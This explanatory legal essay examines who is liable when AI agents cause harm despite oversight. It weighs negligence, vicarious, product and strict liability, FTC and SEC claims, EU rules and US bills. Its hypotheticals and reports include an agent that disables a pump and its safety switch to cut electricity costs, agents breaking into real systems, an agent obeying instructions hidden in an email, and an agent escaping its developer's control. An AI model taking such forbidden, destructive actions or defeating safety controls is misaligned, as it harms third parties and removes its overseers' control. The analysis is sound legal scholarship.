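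General Electric v. Joiner (1997) is the most useful precedent for judging claims that oversight will work on stronger models. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with enormous doses. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, because a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and an opinion. An expert who has tested a monitor on a small model and promises that it will work on a far more capable one leaves a similar gap. Joiner doesn't forbid extrapolation, so the expert could narrow the gap with results from several models of increasing ability, especially if the trend across earlier models correctly predicted the result for the latest one.

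Some state courts, including New York's, mainly ask whether the relevant scientists generally accept a method. Scalable oversight might do badly under that test. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, says it is premature to rank debate and two related methods for agents in commercial use.

Passing the test only lets the expert testify, and jurors may still prefer the other side's expert. They will also want to know when the developer tested the monitor. If it first measured the monitor's detection rate after the accident, the result may help show what the monitor would have caught, but it can't show that the developer had good reason to be confident when it released the agent.

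### When the claim is itself unlawful

A developer that exaggerates its oversight can be liable even if its agents never hurt anyone. Under the FTC Act, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer would therefore need to test its oversight before advertising a 95 per cent detection rate.

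The FTC already enforces these rules against exaggerated claims about AI. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It alleged that they had falsely told customers they offered an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The case was about advertising, but the same legal test would apply to a monitor that didn't do what its seller said.

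The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others may bring safety claims under that test. The agency is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). It had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026). Brinsa expects companies' safety statements and incident logs to become evidence. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC has not said publicly which statements, if any, it doubts.

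Securities law separately protects investors. Fraud generally requires a false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, about something a reasonable investor would consider important, although the SEC can bring some charges over careless statements. In January 2025, the SEC charged Presto Automation, which sold restaurants an AI system for taking orders, in what StoneTurn calls the first such case against a public company. Presto had overstated what the system could do, and people had to step in far more often than its statements to investors suggested. A developer could instead overstate human involvement by telling investors that people review every serious alert when most alerts go unread. In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, said the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures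 Could Trigger Action*.

Vague statements are legally safer than precise ones because courts usually treat a claim like "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone, whereas "our monitor reads every action" is either true or false. "We believe our oversight will keep pace" is an opinion, but it can still mislead if the developer leaves out facts that undercut it, such as a failed test on its newest model. The safest course for a developer is to publish the detection rate together with the false alarm rate, the kind of cases tested and the share of alerts that people read.

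### Best available, or not ready?

A developer may do all this honestly and still have to admit that its monitor, though the best anyone has, may not be good enough. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the developer took reasonable care in releasing the agent.

The developer can argue that courts in negligence cases judge a defendant's conduct against what was possible. If no better monitor existed, the claimant can't name one that the developer failed to use. Every safety method is unproven when people first use it, and some weaknesses appear only in real work. Delay can also harm people, since an agent can't catch a fraud or a dangerous prescription until it is deployed. A rule that required proof of safety in advance would come close to strict liability, because no developer can prove how an agent will behave in every situation.

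The claimant can answer that using the "best available" monitor doesn't make it reasonable to release the agent. Suppose that each month, an agent with full powers would be worth $300,000 to its users but would cause others $500,000 of expected harm, even with the best monitor. The developer shouldn't have released that agent, even though it chose the monitor carefully. If the agent could read records but not change them, it might be worth $200,000 and cause $20,000 of expected harm. A careful developer would release only that version.

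Both sides could cite Simms v Simms (2002), in which an English judge allowed doctors to treat two teenagers dying of a brain disease with a drug that nobody had tested on people with that disease. There was no other treatment, and the judge did not insist on proof that the drug would work. But the two patients were the ones who stood to gain or lose, and their parents wanted the treatment. The bookseller, by contrast, gains nothing from her neighbour's pump agent, and nobody asked for her consent.

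Developers have also shown that waiting is possible. According to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), OpenAI delayed its newest model in September over safety concerns, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A claimant would quote both, but the delay is better evidence because it shows that a single company can postpone a launch. Amodei's statement is weaker because someone can believe the whole industry should slow down without thinking that a particular release is careless.

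The claimant has the stronger argument where the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and borne by strangers, and the developer has it where mistakes are small and easy to undo. In the developer's case, users' experience may also be the quickest way to improve the monitor. Most agents fall between these cases, and their developers rarely have to choose between full release and none. A developer can start small, as FINRA advises for trading algorithms, and decide in advance what detection rate and response time would justify widening the agent's powers. If it misses its own targets and expands anyway because a rival has just launched, it will have a very hard time persuading a jury that it was relying on the best oversight available.

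## Who pays when careful oversight still fails?

In another version of the flood example, everyone was careful. The developer tested its agent thoroughly and fixed the problems it found. The property company took all the precautions it had missed before, including the switch that starts the pump when water rises. One night the agent, still trying to cut the electricity bill, used an unknown flaw in the pump's controller to disable both the pump and the switch. The bookseller lost $80,000 of stock.

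The plaintiff recovers nothing in negligence because both companies took reasonable care. California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't help her, since neither company needs that defense. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule might get her case to a jury, but the companies should still win there because they were careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, tells companies to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk to outsiders.

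People injured by careful drivers can also go uncompensated, so this result is not unique to AI. But the property company keeps whatever the agent saves on electricity, while its neighbour bears the loss. Lawyers have proposed several ways of shifting that loss to one of the companies, and the neighbour would win under only some of them.

### If the agent were an employee

If a night porter had carelessly switched off the pump to save electricity, vicarious liability would have made the property company pay for the books, however carefully it had supervised him. By replacing the porter with software, the company saves his wages and avoids that liability. This is perhaps the best argument for extending vicarious liability to AI agents.

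The employer pays only for wrongs within the scope of employment. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. A delivery driver who hits someone while stopping for coffee is usually still within that scope. A driver who hits someone after driving to another city to see a friend is on what lawyers call a frolic, and the employer doesn't pay. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable for the actions of an employee with a grudge against it who published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues.

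An act can break an employer's order without being a frolic. In Limpus v London General Omnibus Company (1862), the company had told its drivers in writing not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a rival bus. The company was liable because he had been doing its business, even though he did it badly. If an agent ignores an order to leave the pump alone because it is trying to cut its employer's bill, it is in much the same position as the driver.

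Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that AI agents have no frolics because they exist only to carry out tasks that people gave them. Whatever they do on the way is within the scope of their work, even if nobody intended it. She adds that an AI agent has no money, which suits a rule meant partly to protect victims from employees who can't pay. She thinks liability should fall on whoever was best placed to monitor, supervise and guide the agent, so the bookseller would get her $80,000 from that party. At first that will often be the developer, and later, as agents become common, the operator. If both had control, the victim could collect the whole sum from either.

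Ramakrishnan thinks this stretches the doctrine too far. In his example, an agent sent to buy party supplies gets into an unrelated conversation and defrauds a stranger, and it is hard to see how the fraud served the user. A model that anyone can download also doesn't work for its developer once someone has downloaded it, just as a young person trained by a charity doesn't work for the charity in a later job.

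Lior's claim is right about the pump agent, because everything it did was meant to lower the bill. The claim is less convincing for an agent that obeys instructions an outsider has hidden in an email, because that agent is doing the outsider's work. Making the deployer pay might still be a good idea in that case, but the employment analogy no longer justifies it.

### Was the agent itself careless?

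An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide whether the software did something wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks this is fairly easy when an agent does something that would be an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as hiring a hitman, because an agent that pursues goals has intentions in the sense that matters, whether or not it is conscious. Breaking into a pump controller is fairly close to that kind of wrong. It is harder to say when software has been careless, especially if it produces an answer, such as a diagnosis, without reasoning that people can follow.

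In *Reasonable AI* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes using statistics to judge whether an AI system is negligent. As Ramakrishnan describes this approach, a system is negligent if it performs worse than a suitable baseline. A court might compare a diagnostic tool's error rate with that of careful doctors, or a self-driving car's crash rate with that of ordinary cars. Nobody would have to explain how the system reached its decision.

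The bookseller might well lose under this test. If night porters cause a flood once in every 500 years of looking after a building, and the agent causes one in every 1,000, the agent does better than its baseline. The agent's actions that night would look outrageous in a porter, but the court would treat the flood as one of the accidents that even a good system has.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that the baseline becomes circular. Once nearly all competent doctors use the same model to diagnose an illness, their error rate is the model's error rate, and the model can never fall below the standard. A court could use figures from the last year in which doctors worked unaided, but those would soon be a poor guide to the care patients can expect. For general-purpose agents, there may be no obvious baseline. If a household assistant burns the house down, a court could compare it with human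 housekeepers, with other assistants, or only with assistants built on similar models, and Ramakrishnan finds no principled way to choose.

He also objects that this approach judges the wrong party. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. A court might call the model negligent if it made the answer up, but if it copied the answer from a bad database that its developer had attached, the model did nothing wrong, though the developer may have been very careless. Ramakrishnan concludes that the developer's own conduct should decide the case.

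That is a good reason to keep negligence, but employers of people are subject to both rules, and AI companies could be too. Ramakrishnan answers that judging the model would distort developers' choices. A developer could limit misuse of a model's dangerous hacking ability by training the model to refuse suspicious requests, or by checking users' identities before giving them access to that ability. If courts judge how the model behaves, the developer has a reason to prefer the training even when identity checks would work better. This argument is somewhat persuasive for developers, but it doesn't explain why a landlord should pay for its porter's mistakes and not for its AI agent's.

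Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage. If an agent defrauds someone, vicarious liability would cover the lost money, which ordinary negligence law usually would not.

### If the agent were a defective product

American product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by a defective product. Under it, the bookseller could sue the developer but could not sue the property company, which only used the agent. Courts have not settled whether AI models are products. The judge in the Character Technologies case held that a chatbot was one, and in 2025 a Missouri appeals court said the same of Lyft's ride-hailing app. But a California judge decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products.

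The bookseller would then have to show a defect. One common test resembles the Hand formula, so a developer careful enough to win a negligence case will normally win under this test too. The other test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits her better, because someone who buys an agent to run a building would not expect it to attack the pump. But she isn't the consumer, and Ramakrishnan warns that courts sometimes forget that the injured person and the consumer can be different people. After the Oklahoma City bombing, injured people sued a company over the fertiliser in the bomb, and a court dismissed the claim partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

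Product liability is an awkward fit for oversight. If the developer's monitor raises an alert and an employee wrongly dismisses it, the employee's mistake is not a defect in the product. The monitor may not be part of the product either, if the developer runs it separately and never sold it. Ramakrishnan points out that liability could then depend on how the developer set up its computers. Because product liability covers only what a company sells or distributes, it also misses harm from models stolen from the developer's servers and from internal models like those that broke into Hugging Face.

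The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning. The directive also counts anyone who makes a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so it may cover some internal deployments that American law does not.

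Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that there was likely a defect, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence.

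An agent that hacks a pump looks like an obvious malfunction, but a bookseller in Brussels would recover nothing for her stock because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. A neighbour who kept family furniture in the same basement could claim for it from the developer. He might also have a claim against the maker of the pump controller, since poor cybersecurity can be a defect.

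### If AI were like dynamite

Some activities carry strict liability no matter who is injured or how careful everyone was. The idea goes back to Rylands v Fletcher (1868), in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

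The Restatement (Third) of Torts imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which must meet two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. An agent that runs pumps probably fails the first condition and will soon fail the second too, as such agents become common. The bookseller would fare no better under English law. In Rickards v Lothian (1913), water from an overflowing washbasin in an office building ruined a tenant's stock, and the Privy Council refused to apply the Rylands rule because a water supply is an ordinary use of a building.

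Gabriel Weil wants to apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI models. As Ramakrishnan summarises Weil's argument, a negligence claim must name a precaution that the developer failed to take. If a model causes harm through behaviour that scientists can't yet predict or prevent, there is no such precaution, and the developer pays nothing. Ramakrishnan answers that a jury can find the release itself careless. But if the benefits of a release outweigh its risks, the release is reasonable, and the people it injures still get no compensation.

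Weil also proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. Courts would award them in smaller cases that reveal that risk. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and does $1 million of damage, and one such escape in 10,000 would do $1 trillion. The expected damage from such a disaster is $100 million per escape, so a court would add roughly that to the award.

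This is clever, but nobody can estimate the one-in-10,000 figure with any confidence. Punitive damages also usually require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would drop here. The punitive award here would be 100 times the compensation, and in State Farm v Campbell (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

Judges would have other difficulties with the proposal. They have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous abilities will become more common as more companies build capable models, which weakens the claim that the activity is unusual. Judges would also struggle to decide which abilities count as abnormally dangerous. An agent that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify, but the answer is less clear for one that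 finds flaws in complicated code, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.

A legislature could declare the rule. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a model bill in July that would treat frontier AI like blasting or storing explosives. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead class frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

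### How much oversight, and how much AI?

Strict liability would change the amount of oversight less than people tend to expect, and it probably would not put a person behind every agent. The careful cold-store company has a monitor and lets staff, not the agent, switch units off. On the earlier figures, its agent still spoils about $8,000 of food a month. Even if the company had to pay for that food, it would not spend $50,000 a month on people to review every action, because the food costs far less.

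Making a company pay for every loss, rather than only those caused by its negligence, gives it more reason to develop better monitors when courts can't easily see what it could have done. The company then gains from any precaution that saves more than it costs, including one no expert witness has heard of.

The bigger effect is on how much companies use AI. Suppose the cold-store agent saves the company $5,000 a month after the cost of oversight, but doing the work by hand would avoid the $8,000 loss. Under negligence the company keeps the agent even though other people lose more than it gains, while under strict liability it goes back to manual work. Economists make the same point about a truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery. No court would call the extra miles negligent, but a driver who had to pay for every accident would take the longer route only if the scenery was worth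 the added risk.

Now suppose the agent also runs the freezers at off-peak hours, which saves other electricity users $6,000 a month. Everyone together is $3,000 better off with the agent. But the company can't charge the other users for their savings, so under strict liability it still gives up the agent.

This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability, and he thinks it applies especially to general-purpose models, which benefit many people who never pay the developer. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused an answer about medicine doses, it would train its model to refuse far too many legitimate questions. Weil wants governments to subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to refuse each risky question. The objection is much weaker for the pump agent, since the landlord who chose to use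 the agent gets most of the benefit.

Vicarious liability affects a deployer much as strict liability does, provided the court treats the agent's act as a wrong. Under Diamantis's baseline, a company has little reason to improve an agent that is already slightly better than the average porter. Product liability puts the cost on developers, who will pass some of it on in their prices, but it gives deployers no extra reason to monitor the agents they buy.

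### Companies too poor to pay

All of this assumes that the company can pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns are derived from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Most the developer can expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
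| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is clearly best for everyone else, but under strict liability the developer does best with the basic one, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a reason to do more, because taking care can free it from liability altogether. This incentive works for the advanced programme. If courts accept that programme as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and owes nothing, so it does better than with the basic programme.

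But his figures don't support the same claim about the comprehensive programme. It costs $200 million, and a developer that did nothing would expect to lose only $100 million. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, a purely selfish developer would buy the basic one and risk being held liable. Neither rule is enough for a disaster of this size, which is a good argument for safety regulation or compulsory insurance.

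### Insurance

The bookseller would probably claim on her own insurance first. Her insurer could then take over her right to sue, but it would have no better case than she did. The property company's liability policy wouldn't help, because such policies pay only when the policyholder is legally liable. Unless she has a legal claim, the loss stays with her or her insurer.

Lior hopes that insurers will do some of the supervising. They can advise companies on preventing losses and charge careful ones less, and they could act before courts or legislators settle the rules. In 2024 she noted that firms such as Munich Re and Vouch already sold cover for AI risks. She also acknowledges the usual problems with insurance, including that insured companies may take less care and that the riskiest companies are the most eager to buy it.

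Insurers rely on most policyholders not having accidents at the same time, but a bad update to the model behind many AI agents could flood 3,000 basements in a night. Some insurers would rather not cover this risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A landlord should check whether its policy contains such an exclusion before putting an agent in charge of the pumps.

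Weil favours compulsory insurance for developers of dangerous models. If the developer in the table had to insure the full $200 billion, and the premium matched the expected harm, moving from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would cost an extra $150 million and cut the premium by $800 million. But nobody sells that much cover for a single accident. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and share the cost of a large accident, and even their joint liability is capped at about $16 billion.

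### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, that would be strict liability, but the existing law Bessent defends mostly makes creators liable for carelessness.

That month senators also debated whether the commerce secretary should be able to request proof that AI developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a power might prevent some accidents, but it would not compensate anyone.

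The push for liability grew after agents broke into real systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley argued that the makers of a recklessly made AI product should be responsible if it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. Law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing tort law was flexible enough to provide some accountability, but still urged them to adopt strict liability for developers (both in Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

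By the next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. 葉 (2026), in the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, writes that a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Both tests depend on fault, so the bill would not help the bookseller against two careful companies.

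A draft from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan goes further and would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026) says in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Of these proposals, Trahan's comes closest to covering the flood that happens despite careful supervision.

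The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, its definition of a developer includes someone who makes a system for their own commercial use, so the bill might cover the internal deployments that ordinary product liability misses. But the text on congress.wiki bases the design claim on a failure to exercise reasonable care. The bill also includes a strict liability claim and would let claimants use circumstantial evidence of a defect when the harm is the kind that defects ordinarily cause, according to the National Law Review.

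Another Senate proposal would cover financial harm as well as injury and property damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. That could matter to the café owner across the road, who lost only money. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
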